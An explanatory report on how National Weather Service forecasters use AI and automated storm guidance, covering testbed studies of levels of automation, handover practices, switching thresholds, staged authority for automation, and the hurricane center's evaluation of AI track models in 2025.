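Matthew Kramar, the science and operations officer at the National Weather Service's Pittsburgh office, completes his own analysis before checking whether an AI map agrees with it, according to Morrison, a reporter for Pittsburgh's Public Source. Kramar feels more confident when the map agrees and asks himself why when it doesn't.

Kramar added the step partly because his office dismissed an AI model's tornado forecast in May 2024. The model, Nadocast, gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of Pittsburgh two days ahead, and the chance seemed to rise as the day approached. Kramar says those numbers were hundreds of times higher than average. He and his colleagues examined the underlying weather data, saw nothing worrying and concluded that the model must be wrong. On May 11 there were three confirmed tornadoes. Nadocast again showed a small chance before May 17,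 when there were six. Kramar said that, in hindsight, the office probably should have issued some kind of alert.

Two successes don't prove that the forecasters should have trusted the model. If Nadocast gives a 4% chance of tornadoes on 50 days, they should occur on about two of those days, and people will remember those two. To judge the model, the office would need to count the other 48 days too. A low probability two days ahead also calls for a different response than a warning does, such as adding staff or telling emergency managers that the risk is unusual.

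The episode does show that forming an independent opinion isn't enough, because the Pittsburgh forecasters had one and used it to dismiss the model. The useful part of Kramar's routine comes when he and the model disagree. He can then look for the variable that raised the model's estimate, check whether recent observations support it, and ask a colleague who hasn't seen either forecast. The experiments in which other kinds of experts and volunteers committed to an answer first suggest that the routine will reduce reliance on bad advice but may also make people resist good advice.

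Analysing first also takes time, so it suits a forecast for the day after tomorrow or the start of a shift, before storms develop. With six storms on the screen, a forecaster could do it for the most dangerous one and use the software to look for others. Jim Kurdzo, a radar researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, told Morrison that AI could help when someone tracking several dangerous storms fails to notice a less obvious tornado.

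### Saying what would change one's mind

A forecaster can make disagreements with AI guidance more productive by deciding beforehand what evidence would settle them. Before opening the guidance, the forecaster might write: "I expect no tornadoes. I would change that if the wind near the ground turned to the southeast by three o'clock." If the model then shows a risk, the forecaster can check the wind and will find it harder to explain the risk away.

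Some evidence for this comes from *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), which asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. People judged their chances of being right more accurately if they had to write down a reason why their answer might be wrong, but writing a reason why it might be right made no difference. The benefit may be smaller for forecasters, because forecasting a storm is very different from answering a quiz and they get far more feedback than the participants did. But the note takes less than a minute, and the office can later check whether people acted on what they wrote.

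### Separating monitoring from warning

A forecaster issuing warnings has to concentrate on individual storms and can easily miss a change in the surrounding air that will affect all of them. Offices can assign a second person, the mesoanalyst, to watch the wider situation. Stuart and colleagues describe a workshop on this role and report that forecasters in a radar experiment suggested redistributing duties to avoid mental overload. They also propose choosing the team for each event by individual strengths, so that someone excellent at reading radar isn't answering the telephone.

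These are forecasters' suggestions, and Stuart and colleagues cite no comparison of warnings from divided and undivided teams. Dividing the work could reduce awareness, because the person issuing warnings no longer studies the environment and depends on a colleague to pass on what matters. A short spoken update every 15 minutes would help, as would a rule that the person monitoring takes on no warnings unless the shift leader reassigns the role. Without that rule, the person monitoring will start issuing warnings when the office gets busy, which is when someone most needs to watch everything else.

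### Manual cases and replays

Snellman's comparison with the athlete suggests that forecasters should practise regularly without the software, and the pilots' results suggest practising the reasoning in particular. Practice should therefore include detecting the threat, explaining it and deciding what to do, as well as drawing the outline by hand. Live storms aren't ideal for this if forecasters do better with the software, because the public would get poorer warnings. An office can have forecasters make manual forecasts on quiet days, with the guidance hidden until they finish, and use recorded storms for the dangerous cases.

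*Simulated NWS Tornado Warning Decisions Using Rapid-Scan Radar Data* (Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues) provides a good model for replaying events, although its purpose was to test a faster radar. In the summer of 2012, 12 forecasters each worked through four recorded events in simulated real time. They started with a recorded weather briefing, used their normal warning software and got telephone calls from "spotters" at set moments. Two of the four events produced no tornado, so the forecasters could not assume that one was coming.

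Forecasters then watched a recording of their own screen and described what they had been thinking, while a researcher wrote a timeline. They went through the recording again to add details, identified their most important judgements and said what other information might have changed those judgements. They learned what had happened only after finishing these steps. This order matters because people who know that a tornado occurred tend to remember having expected it.

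The replays showed differences that an office would rarely see in live work, where each storm usually has one forecaster. For one weak tornado, lead times ranged from 9 to 34 minutes, even though all the forecasters had the same data. Comparing their timelines could show whether those who warned earlier had noticed something, had a lower threshold for warning or were just lucky.

The experiment had no group that trained without replays, so it can't show that replays improve forecasting. Research on debriefing in other kinds of work is encouraging. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. An office that uses automation should also include software faults in some of its replays and run others without software.

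Unaided replays could also supply the missing evidence on deskilling. Suppose forecasters catch 80% of tornadic storms without help before the software arrives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a later fall to 70%, the agency would need to test them on roughly 290 tornadic cases beforehand and another 290 afterward. A group of 100 forecasters could cover each round by replaying three tornadic storms each, along with some harmless storms to measure false alarms. The storms would need to be equally difficult in both rounds, and the agency should introduce the software at different offices on randomly chosen dates. Scores from offices still waiting for it would show whether unaided performance was changing for some other reason, a check that the colonoscopy study lacked.

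## Changing the level while an event unfolds

Practising without the software prepares forecasters to take over from it, but during a real event they also have to judge when to do so. A storm that needs only a glance at four o'clock may need a forecaster's full attention twenty minutes later, and by six the forecaster may want to hand it back to the software. Karstens and colleagues studied these changes in the Oklahoma testbed, where forecasters could use levels of automation from fully manual to fully automated.

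### Four springs in the testbed

The researchers ran a three-week test every spring from 2014 to 2017. Thirty forecasters took part, including three who came twice, and 27 emergency managers joined them from 2015. On a typical day, the forecasters worked through one recorded event, replayed as if live, and one live event. The emergency managers used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens. Forecasters explained their thinking aloud, and the software logged their changes.

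The developers changed the software after each spring to fix the problems they had seen. The table covers the three years in which forecasters could choose between levels. It counts only forecasts that a person handled, so it leaves out storms that forecasters left entirely to the software.

| Year | How forecasters changed level | Levels they used |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Moving the outline on the map took it away from the software | About 60% manual; the rest split between forecaster-drawn and machine-drawn areas |
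| 2016 | A checkbox controlled the outline, but forecasters could not move freely between levels | Over 80% machine-drawn areas; the rest split between the other two |
| 2017 | Forecasters could take control and give it back | More balanced, but still mostly machine-drawn areas |

The table can't show whether forecasters came to trust the software more, because the tools changed every year. In 2015, the method for taking over an outline confused people. That year's total also appears to include tornado forecasts, for which the software still offered first guesses that forecasters rarely used. Later totals probably exclude tornado forecasts, which would lower the manual share even if nobody's habits had changed.

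The 2016 figure has a different problem. James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters’ Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, studied the nine forecasters who took part that spring. They report that once a forecaster took over part of a forecast, the software could not take it back. Anyone who redrew an outline had to keep redrawing it until the storm died, which gave forecasters a strong reason not to start. Karstens and colleagues describe the checkbox as working in both directions, but agree that the 2016 tools did not let forecasters move properly between levels. Some forecasters also reshaped machine-drawn outlines, but the software discarded their changes when they issued the forecast. The log would have counted those forecasts as machine-drawn, even though the forecasters had tried to change them.

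When forecasters shared the work with the software, they overrode some parts of its first guess much more often than others.

| Part of the first guess | Share of forecasts in which forecasters overrode it |
|---|---|
| Discussion text | More than 80% |
| Trend in the probability | More than 80% |
| Speed | 40–50% |
| Direction | 40–50% |
| Outline of the hazard area | About 10% in 2016 and 20% in 2017 |

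Forecasters mostly let the software draw and move the outlines while they wrote the text and set the probabilities. This division suited the emergency managers. When six of them rated the parts of a forecast in 2017, all six gave the discussion text ten out of ten. They rated the storm's arrival time second. Arrival time depends on an up-to-date outline and motion, and the software can refresh the outline every two minutes, while a busy forecaster can't.

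Forecasters kept the software's probability about 5% of the time in 2016 and 30% in 2017. Karstens and colleagues attribute the rise to better guidance, because the software had started to predict how the probability would change instead of reducing it at a steady rate. They did not compare the accuracy of the edited probabilities with that of the ones forecasters replaced, so the high override rate doesn't show that the overrides helped.

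The study also did not show which level gave better warnings. The closest evidence is a three-month comparison, in which the software's unedited plumes and official warnings covered similar shares of reported events at each lead time. The comparison included only plumes that contained a storm report or were nearest to one, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. Even accuracy scores for each level could mislead, because forecasters chose the level themselves. If they took over forecasts for the most difficult storms, manual forecasts would score worse than automated ones even if taking control had improved every forecast.

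### Which storms forecasters took over

The forecasters' choices depended mostly on the severity of the hazard. Karstens and colleagues conclude that minor hazards should be fully automated, the most severe ones should be handled fully manually, and control should pass from one to the other when a storm's severity changes enough. They base this rule on what forecasters did and said they needed. It is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested it against a different rule.

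Changing the level of automation during an event has the same weakness as letting software pick out the routine cases. James and colleagues found that forecasters looked first at the storms to which the software gave the highest probabilities, so warnings for a dangerous storm that the software underestimates may stay fully automated.

Tornado forecasts stayed manual in 2016 and 2017, after the software had produced far too many first guesses in 2015. Forecasters drew small circles or ellipses around individual areas of rotation, usually less than half the size of the areas they used for severe thunderstorms. James and colleagues found that updating a tornado forecast took 302.5 seconds on average, compared with 163 seconds for a severe thunderstorm forecast.

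Tornado updates took roughly 140 seconds longer than updates for other hazards, and much of the extra time seems to have gone into judgement rather than drawing. Setting the probability trend took more than 70 seconds for tornadoes and less than 20 for other hazards. Choosing between a warning and a lesser advisory took more than 70 seconds for tornadoes and less than 15 for other hazards. Together, these two steps account for at least 105 seconds of the difference, although the averages for individual steps don't add up exactly because forecasters skipped some steps in some updates. Better machine-drawn tornado outlines might therefore save less time than developers expect.

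The case for manual outlines may also have weakened. Since 2021 the tornado algorithm TORP has given forecasters a location and a probability for each circulation, and it does this much better than the 2015 software did. *The Experimental Warning Program 2022–2023 Experiment Summary* (Berry, Lyza and colleagues, 2024) reports that testing continued with 37 forecasters over six weeks in 2022 and 2023.

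A forecaster can take partial control from the software. Karstens and colleagues identify six kinds of transfer, three towards the forecaster and three towards the software. The table's last column adds the level of automation that each transfer leads to.

| Transfer | Who controls the outline | Who controls motion, probability and text | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over everything | Forecaster | Forecaster | 1 |
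| Take over the outline | Forecaster | Software keeps at least one | 2 |
| Take over other items | Software | Forecaster takes at least one | 3 |
| Give back other items | Forecaster | Software | 2 |
| Give back the outline | Software | Forecaster keeps at least one | 3 |
| Give back everything | Software | Software | 4 |

A forecaster might begin by adding a sentence to an automated forecast, which changes it from level 4 to level 3. If the storm becomes dangerous, the forecaster takes over everything. As the storm weakens, the forecaster hands the outline back to the automation first, because it takes the most upkeep, but keeps writing the text for the emergency managers who are still following the storm.

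### When the software loses a storm

Some changes of level were caused by the tracking software, not the weather. The software outlines storms on each new radar image and matches them to the outlines on the previous one. A match can fail for a good reason, such as two storms merging, but sometimes the algorithm loses track of a storm that has barely changed. The old outline may then disappear, be replaced by one or more new ones, or become part of another storm's outline.

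In 2015, forecasters dealt with these failures by taking control of the outline, which stopped the error but left them with another storm to maintain by hand. Early in the 2016 test, the software merged storms without any notice. A forecaster could edit one storm, work on another, and return to find the first forecast gone, along with its discussion history. Emergency managers, who used that history to follow the storm, lost it too.

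During the 2016 test, the developers changed the software so that a forecaster's version of a storm stayed on the map after a tracking failure, and the software hid any new machine outline that overlapped it. A blue outline showed the merger or split the software proposed. The forecaster could block the proposal, or accept it and transfer the earlier information to the new outline. If the storm had simply disappeared from the tracking, the forecaster could end the forecast or keep it.

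This worked well when failures were rare, because forecasters could repair the track without interrupting the information that emergency managers received. When neighbouring storms repeatedly merged and split, repairing tracks became a substantial task of its own, and the approach worked less well. In 2017 the developers added an algorithm that looks for the most plausible continuous track. It seemed to prevent many of the needless failures, but Karstens and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal.

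Keeping the last version a person approved is a sensible default, because the public still gets a forecast while the forecaster is busy elsewhere. But this is safe only for a short time. After a storm splits, one half may move out of the approved area, so the screen should show how long a proposal has been waiting.

### Workload in the testbed

Researchers measured workload in these tests with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Scores run from 0 to 100. James and colleagues give the 2016 average as 46.6 in their summary and 49.9 in their results. They consider it similar to the average across 237 publications that used the questionnaire.

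Two conference papers cover the next two years: *Forecaster's Mental Workload While Issuing Probabilitistic Hazard Information (PHI)* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2018) and *Forecaster’s Mental Workload while Issuing Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)* (James and Ling, 2019).

| Year | Task or software | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Severe thunderstorms, with automation | 44 |
| 2016 | Lightning, with automation | 47 |
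| 2016 | Tornadoes, by hand | 58 |
| 2017 | Web prototype, all hazards | 53.7 |
| 2017 | Version in Hazard Services | 58.2 |
| 2018 | Severe thunderstorms only | 34.4 |
| 2018 | Tornadoes only | 60.9 |
| 2018 | Both | 48.3 |

Tornado work was the most demanding in both years when the hazards were separated. This doesn't prove that automation would have made it easier, because tornadoes also kill more people, develop faster and require closer study of the radar. Such comparisons are hard to make. In 2018, forecasters responsible for both hazards reported less workload than those responsible for tornadoes alone. The extra task is unlikely to have made their work easier, and more probably the storms or the people differed.

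Workload differed between the recorded cases of 2016, although nine forecasters are too few for precise figures. When several large supercells were producing tornadoes near Oklahoma City, workload averaged 72.1 for the tornado forecasters and 39.2 for those handling severe thunderstorms. With scattered, short-lived storms around Atlanta, the averages were 39.8 for the tornado forecasters and 48.1 for the severe-thunderstorm forecasters. Automation often had trouble following short-lived storms, so forecasters had to take over more of them. Less dangerous storms can therefore create more work when the software handles them badly.

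Forecasters responsible for severe thunderstorms issued an average of 21.5 updates during a recorded case. At 163 seconds each, these updates took about 58 minutes, or half to two-thirds of the time in cases that lasted between 90 minutes and two hours.

In the 2017 tests, forecasters who had too many storms to handle tried to keep every forecast current, which left less time for studying the radar. The gaps between updates then grew, and eventually the forecasters lost awareness of the situation. An office that reduces the load only after updates run late is acting too late, because forecasters have already been neglecting the radar by then.

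### What should trigger a change

Five kinds of signal can justify changing the level during an event. Each can also mislead.

| Trigger | Example | Usual response | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard severity | Rotation tightens near a town | The forecaster takes over that storm | The software may have underestimated another storm |
| Workload | The forecaster hasn't studied the radar for ten minutes | Software or a colleague takes the weaker storms | The storm that takes the most time may also be the most dangerous |
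| Machine error | The plume points away from the storm's path | The forecaster takes over the faulty item | The same fault may affect other items |
| Missing data | A radar stops sending scans | The forecaster uses another radar and treats the output as old | The display may still look normal |
| Disagreement with observations | A spotter reports a funnel cloud where the probability is low | The forecaster investigates before changing anything | The report may be late, mistaken or about another storm |

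Missing data can be the hardest problem to notice. Radars finish their scans at different times, so the system that Calhoun and colleagues describe takes tornado detections from the previous eight minutes and projects them forward to the present. This prevents plumes from flickering, but it could also keep a plume moving across the map for several minutes after its radar has failed. Showing the age of the newest scan beside the probability would expose the problem.

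Two sources can disagree without either being wrong. In *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool*, Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens analysed how forecasters in the 2017 test handled a recorded Kansas storm. Observers reported a tornado that surprised one forecaster, because the radar didn't suggest a lasting circulation. He issued a warning about five minutes after the tornado touched down, then lowered it to an advisory. The report was correct, but the tornado had lasted only about 90 seconds, so his doubts about the circulation were reasonable too. The same storm later produced two much longer tornadoes, so it would have been a mistake to stop watching it.

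Severity and workload are often reasons to change the level of automation in opposite directions. In a major outbreak, more storms deserve manual control, but the forecaster has less time for each. The forecaster can make time to control one storm manually by returning others to automation, whereas using one level for every storm wouldn't resolve the conflict.

Suppose that in every ten minutes a manual storm takes three minutes of the forecaster's time, a storm with a machine-drawn outline takes one, and a fully automated storm takes a 15-second glance. One manual storm, four shared ones and seven automated ones then take

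3 + 4 + 1.75 = 8.75 minutes.

If one of the shared storms becomes dangerous and the forecaster takes it over completely, the total rises to 10.75 minutes, more than the time available. Leaving two of the other three shared storms to the software brings it down to 9.25 minutes. A forecaster who takes over a storm without handing others to the software will still save the time somewhere, probably by looking at the radar less.

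### Adaptive or adaptable

In adaptable automation the person changes the level of automation, while in adaptive automation the system changes it. The storm software was meant to be adaptable, since forecasters decided what to take over. But its unannounced mergers replaced the forecaster's version with the machine's, which in effect made the automation adaptive, though nobody had designed it that way. The blue outline was a compromise in which the software proposed a change and the forecaster accepted or blocked it.

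Adaptive systems can change the level of automation in response to an event, a drop in the person's performance, or a measurement, such as brain activity, that suggests overload. Their main advantage is that an overloaded person doesn't have to notice the overload and find time to change the level. The obvious disadvantage is that the change can surprise the person. If the level changes for one storm while a forecaster is working on another, the forecaster may not know who is responsible for the first.

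Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) compared the two approaches in *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Under Different Levels of Environmental Stress*. They trained 36 people for three hours to run a simulated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, partly in loud noise. One group chose the level of automation. The system changed the level for the other two groups, in response to events for one and to their performance for the other. No arrangement gave clearly better performance. People who chose the level managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

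Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) got a different result in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*. In one of their two experiments, the system used participants' brain activity to decide when to automate a tracking task, and in the other, participants decided. Those with the adaptive system reported less workload and were more aware of their instrument settings. So choosing the level can give people a greater sense of control, but it can also be an extra task. The results may differ because this adaptive system responded to brain activity, while the other study's adaptive modes responded to events or performance.

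Which tasks the system automates may matter as much as who switches the automation on and off. In *Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions*, Kaber, Wright and colleagues (2005) had 40 people do a simulated air traffic control task, with automation that switched on and off according to their workload. They coped better when carrying out actions passed between person and computer than when analysing information or making decisions did. For storms, this would favour passing the job of drawing the outline between person and computer, while the same person decides throughout whether to warn.

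Adaptive automation can also return work to people to keep them alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, with three 30-minute sessions of simulated flying. Participants flew the aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine. Everyone missed many of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then had to monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants whose engine monitoring had stayed automated. A forecaster could likewise handle one moderate storm manually during a quiet part of the shift, but shouldn't have to when six storms are already waiting.

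None of the participants in these experiments was issuing weather warnings, so the results can't settle how an office should switch between levels of automation. They do suggest a cautious arrangement in which the software can call a person's attention to a storm without prior approval, because that means another person looks at it, but can't take a storm away from a forecaster without agreement, because the forecaster might be relying on information the software doesn't have. If the forecaster is too busy to respond to a call for attention, it should pass to a colleague.

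### Testing a rule on one storm

The second tornado-producing supercell in North Dakota on June 28, 2025 shows how hard it is to write a good switching rule. Calhoun and colleagues give the following sequence of events, with times in Coordinated Universal Time (five hours ahead of local time).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:27 | A tornado plume appears; its probability peaks at 41% |
| 03:01 | The plume ends |
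| 03:16 | A new plume appears at 45% |
| 03:18 | Its probability reaches 83% |
| 03:25 | The office issues a tornado warning as the first tornado report arrives |
| 03:32 | Another plume appears farther east on the storm, at 38% |
| 03:34 | Reports of tornadoes from the older circulation end, and its probability soon falls below 25% |
| 03:36 | The eastern plume reaches 92% |
| 03:44 | The office issues a new warning as another tornado report arrives |

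Under a simple rule, the forecaster would control the storm while its tornado probability was at least 40%, and the software would control it otherwise. The forecaster would have taken over at 03:16. Soon after 03:34, control of the older circulation would have returned to the software, just as a new one was becoming more dangerous. Handing back the dying circulation was reasonable, but treating the storm as over would have been a serious mistake. The rule should therefore use the highest probability anywhere on the storm, and the forecaster's notes should move to the new circulation too.

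A single threshold also makes control switch back and forth when the probability hovers around it. In an invented example, six readings taken two minutes apart are 38%, 43%, 39%, 44%, 37% and 42%. With a threshold of 40%, control switches five times in ten minutes, although the storm has hardly changed. If the forecaster takes control at 40% but releases it only below 25%, control switches once. Thermostats use the same principle to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

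Forecasters can overreact to small changes even when software doesn't prompt them. In the test that Gillespie and colleagues analysed, another forecaster working on the Kansas storm kept raising the tornado probability, then seeing a weaker storm on the next radar scan. By the time the forecaster had issued a lower figure, the storm looked better organised again. The forecaster issued nine updates before the first long-lived tornado. Eventually, the forecaster decided to keep the probability between 40% and 60% because the surrounding air still favoured tornadoes. Staying in that range had much the same effect as separate thresholds.

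The automated plumes already use part of this idea. Once a tornado detection reaches 30%, their filter keeps it even if it later drops below that figure. The developers made this change after forecasters complained that plumes disappeared and then reappeared in roughly the same place.

Separate thresholds reduce the number of switches but keep the forecaster on a storm for longer. They don't help if the probability falls below the release threshold and then recovers. This storm had no tornado plume for 15 minutes after 03:01, so no release threshold would have kept the forecaster in charge. The rule also needs a waiting time. For example, it could release the storm only after its highest probability has stayed below 25% for a set number of minutes.

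The cost of coming back offers a way to choose that number. Suppose that keeping a quiet storm under manual control costs two minutes in every ten, and that a forecaster who has released it needs six minutes to understand it again. Thirty minutes of waiting costs as much as one return. If the forecaster releases the storm after 30 quiet minutes, three outcomes are possible:

- The storm strengthens within 30 minutes. Keeping it was the right choice, and the forecaster has wasted nothing.
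- It strengthens later. The forecaster spends six minutes waiting and six returning, when releasing it at once would have cost only the second six.
- It never strengthens. The forecaster has wasted six minutes.

The rule therefore wastes at most six minutes per quiet spell compared with perfect foresight. The rule accounts only for the forecaster's time. The wait should be longer if a late return could also delay a tornado warning, and shorter if another storm needs attention now.

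Forecasters should be able to take control of a storm much faster than they release it. The storm's tornado probability rose from 45% to 83% in one two-minute update, seven minutes before the first tornado report. Waiting for another reading to confirm the rise would have used up two of those seven minutes. A false reading would have taken up only a few minutes of the forecaster's attention, because taking over a storm doesn't commit anyone to issuing a warning. A rule that issued warnings automatically would have more reason to wait for confirmation, especially since stray radar energy contaminated another storm's tornado probabilities later that night.

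All these thresholds come from one storm whose outcome is known. An office would need to test them on many recorded storms, including ones that never produced a tornado, and count both unnecessary and late takeovers.

### Handing over a storm

Changing the level of automation is also a handover, and information can be lost during it. The same applies when one forecaster replaces another, or when a storm crosses into another office's area. James and Ling report that forecasters in 2018 had to talk to agree on when to hand over storms between offices, which added to their work.

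The storm's discussion text can do some of this job. In the testbed, forecasters found their own earlier entries useful when they came back to a storm, and the 2017 display put all the entries in order. A complete handover should cover the following:

- **Which storm it is.** Give its location as well as its number, because the software may assign a new number when storms merge or split.
- **Which warnings are in force.** Stumpf, in *2021 Hazard Services*, notes that current policy doesn't allow an update to extend a warning's area or time. The person taking over needs to know how far the warning reaches and when a new one will be necessary.
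- **Who controls each part.** State separately who has the outline, the motion, the probability, the text and the decision to warn.
- **What will probably happen next.** Include the next town in the path and the evidence that would change this forecast.
- **What is wrong with the data or software.** Mention missing scans, suspicious probabilities and any proposed merger that still needs an answer.
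- **What remains to be done.** A spotter may be waiting for a call, or an emergency manager for an arrival time.
- **When control should change again.** Agree on the thresholds and the waiting time before they are needed.

The person taking over should then repeat the main danger and the next deadline, and the previous forecaster should remain responsible until that happens. When the software hands over a storm, it can't check whether the forecaster has understood, but the screen can still display most of these items together and require the forecaster to accept the storm, so that an unanswered alert doesn't count as a handover.

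Several signs suggest that a switch has gone badly:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Control changes back within a few minutes | The thresholds are too close together, or there is no waiting time |
| Two people update the same storm, or nobody does | Nobody confirmed who was responsible |
| The warning area jumps although the storm hasn't | The forecaster and the software were using different motions |
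| The storm's number changes and its history disappears | The software lost track, or the new outline did not inherit the old information |
| A forecaster's changes vanish when the forecast goes out | The screen offers controls that don't work at the current level |
| The forecaster can't name the next town in the path | The handover transferred the task without the understanding |
| Updates to other storms suddenly become late | The forecaster took over one storm without releasing any |

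Most of these problems can be found in the software's log, but someone still has to find out why they happened. In 2016, forecasts took about a minute longer to produce than in the other years. Karstens and colleagues suspected the unclear outline controls and two additional tasks: choosing a probability threshold for the warning's boundary and adding a separate confidence label. Before the 2017 test, they fixed the controls, removed the threshold and combined the label with the probability, and the times came down again. Because they changed all three at once, they couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

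## Raising or lowering the level for good

If the log shows that forecasters on every shift hand the same kind of storm to the software, an office may want to make that permanent. A permanent change requires more evidence than a switch during one event, because a forecaster who hands over a storm has just looked at it, while a permanent change also covers storms that nobody has looked at.

### Five stages of authority

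The cautious way to raise the level is in stages, so that each stage produces evidence for the next. The scheme below is a suggestion, not an official standard.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter it | Who signs | What sends the software back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running: forecasters on shift can't see the output | It works on recorded storms | The office's science officer | Crashes, late output or faults that the recordings didn't reveal |
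| 2. Optional guidance: forecasters may open it | A full season of live scores close to the experts', with a list of known faults | The science officer and the lead forecasters | Forecasters who use it do worse than those who don't |
| 3. Default first guess: it fills in the warning, and a person approves | Forecasters do better with it than without it, and catch most planted faults | The head of the office | Forecasters approve bad proposals, or spend longer repairing drafts than writing their own |
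| 4. Issue subject to veto | Unedited proposals do as well as approved ones, including on the busiest days, and people have time to use the veto | The agency's head of warnings, after consulting emergency managers | Forecasters stop many warnings and are usually right, or a serious false warning gets past them |
| 5. Automatic issue | Vetoes hardly ever improve the result, enough severe events have occurred, and a correction message is ready | The agency's director, after an outside review | A serious unexplained error, or any of the changes described below |

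Forecasters must not see the machine's output during silent running, because they will change their warnings if they do, and the office will have no unaided warnings to compare with the output. The office should also save the unedited output at every later stage. Otherwise, once people start editing, it can't calculate the machine's own score, which is one of the three that a fair comparison needs.

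Making optional guidance the default first guess is a bigger change than it looks. Forecasters who choose to open a product probably know its tendencies, but once it is the default, tired forecasters who have never studied it will also start from it.

Raising the level of automation should require a meeting, but any shift leader should be able to lower it by a stage within a minute. Only the person who signed off on the higher level should be able to restore it. Lowering the level needlessly takes up some of the forecasters' time, but leaving a faulty system in place can lead to a missed warning.

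Many systems should never reach the top stage. Tornado warnings could stay at stage 3 indefinitely, while earthquake alerts have to be automatic. One system can also be at different stages for different hazards. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that NOAA put its AI weather models into live operation while scientists were still improving the models' hurricane forecasts. Hurricane forecasters planned to keep evaluating one of these models through the 2026 season.

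### Why rare events make proof slow

Suppose the software misses a fraction *p* of dangerous events. The chance that it gets through *n* independent events without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Events without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
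|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An office with five tornadoes a year would need 12 years to collect the events required in the second row and 60 years for the third. A single miss lengthens the wait, because showing a miss rate below 1% then takes about 470 events.

Sixty such offices could collect 300 events in one year by pooling their records, but the pooled miss rate can hide poor performance in one region. If the software misses 20% of tornadoes in a region that has 5% of all tornadoes, and misses none elsewhere, its overall miss rate is 1%.

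The events also have to be independent, but tornadoes from the same outbreak form in similar air, so a model that gets one wrong may get the others wrong too. A standard correction divides the number of events by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of events in each outbreak and *r* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With 30 outbreaks of ten tornadoes and an *r* of 0.2, the 300 tornadoes count as about 107 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2.8%.

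Nobody expects tornado software to catch every tornado, so the useful question is usually whether it misses more than the forecasters do. Only the tornadoes that one caught and the other missed help answer this. Suppose there are 16 of these, of which the forecasters caught 12 and the software caught four. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about 8% of the time. If they disagree on one tornado in ten, the office needs about 160 tornadoes to get those 16 cases.

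A record of this kind applies to only one version of the software. If the developer releases a new version every spring and the region has 60 events a year, live evidence alone can never lower the bound for the current version below 5%.

### What recordings and simulations can add

Replays solve part of this problem, as they do for earthquake software. Within days, an office can test a new version on hundreds of recorded or simulated storms, with faults added.

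One weakness is that the software may have learned from the same cases. AI weather models train on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring these models against the reanalysis they trained on favours them unfairly. A reanalysis may also include observations that arrived too late for the original forecast.

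A replay must therefore use only what forecasters could have had at the time. For example, the National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms for the National Weather Service, issues its noon forecast at 3 pm, but the noon run of the GFS weather model finishes at about 4 pm (all times are in Coordinated Universal Time). Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, instead score an earlier run, shifted to match the storm's current position. They also note that some AI models weren't consistently available on time in 2025, which a replay would not reveal.

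Simulated storms can only do what the simulation's equations allow, and simulated faults include only those somebody thought of. People taking part in a replay also know that no one will die if they are wrong. Poor results in replays can therefore be a good reason to reject a new version, but moving to a higher stage also requires evidence from live events.

### AI at the National Hurricane Center

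Every six hours the centre forecasts each tropical storm's track and strength up to five days ahead. Hogsett and Santos, in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, divide the centre's adoption of AI models into learning, experimenting, experimental implementation and full operational integration. The centre reached experimental implementation in 2025, with models from Google DeepMind, NOAA and the European weather centre, ECMWF.

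According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, National Hurricane Center staff and their partners tested the AI tools before using them for operational decisions. Forecasters then began consulting them as one source among many. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that operational use began in late June 2025. The centre kept the AI models out of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast, until it had scores for the season.

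The table gives the average error, in nautical miles, in the forecast position of the storm's centre. Cangialosi and colleagues compare the official forecast with the models on the same cases.

| 2025 season | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic: DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic: GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
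| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's track error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days ahead. The forecasters could see DeepMind's output, so they would have done better on average by copying it for that part of the forecast. Hogsett's claim that the official forecast surpasses any individual model was therefore too strong for tracks in 2025.

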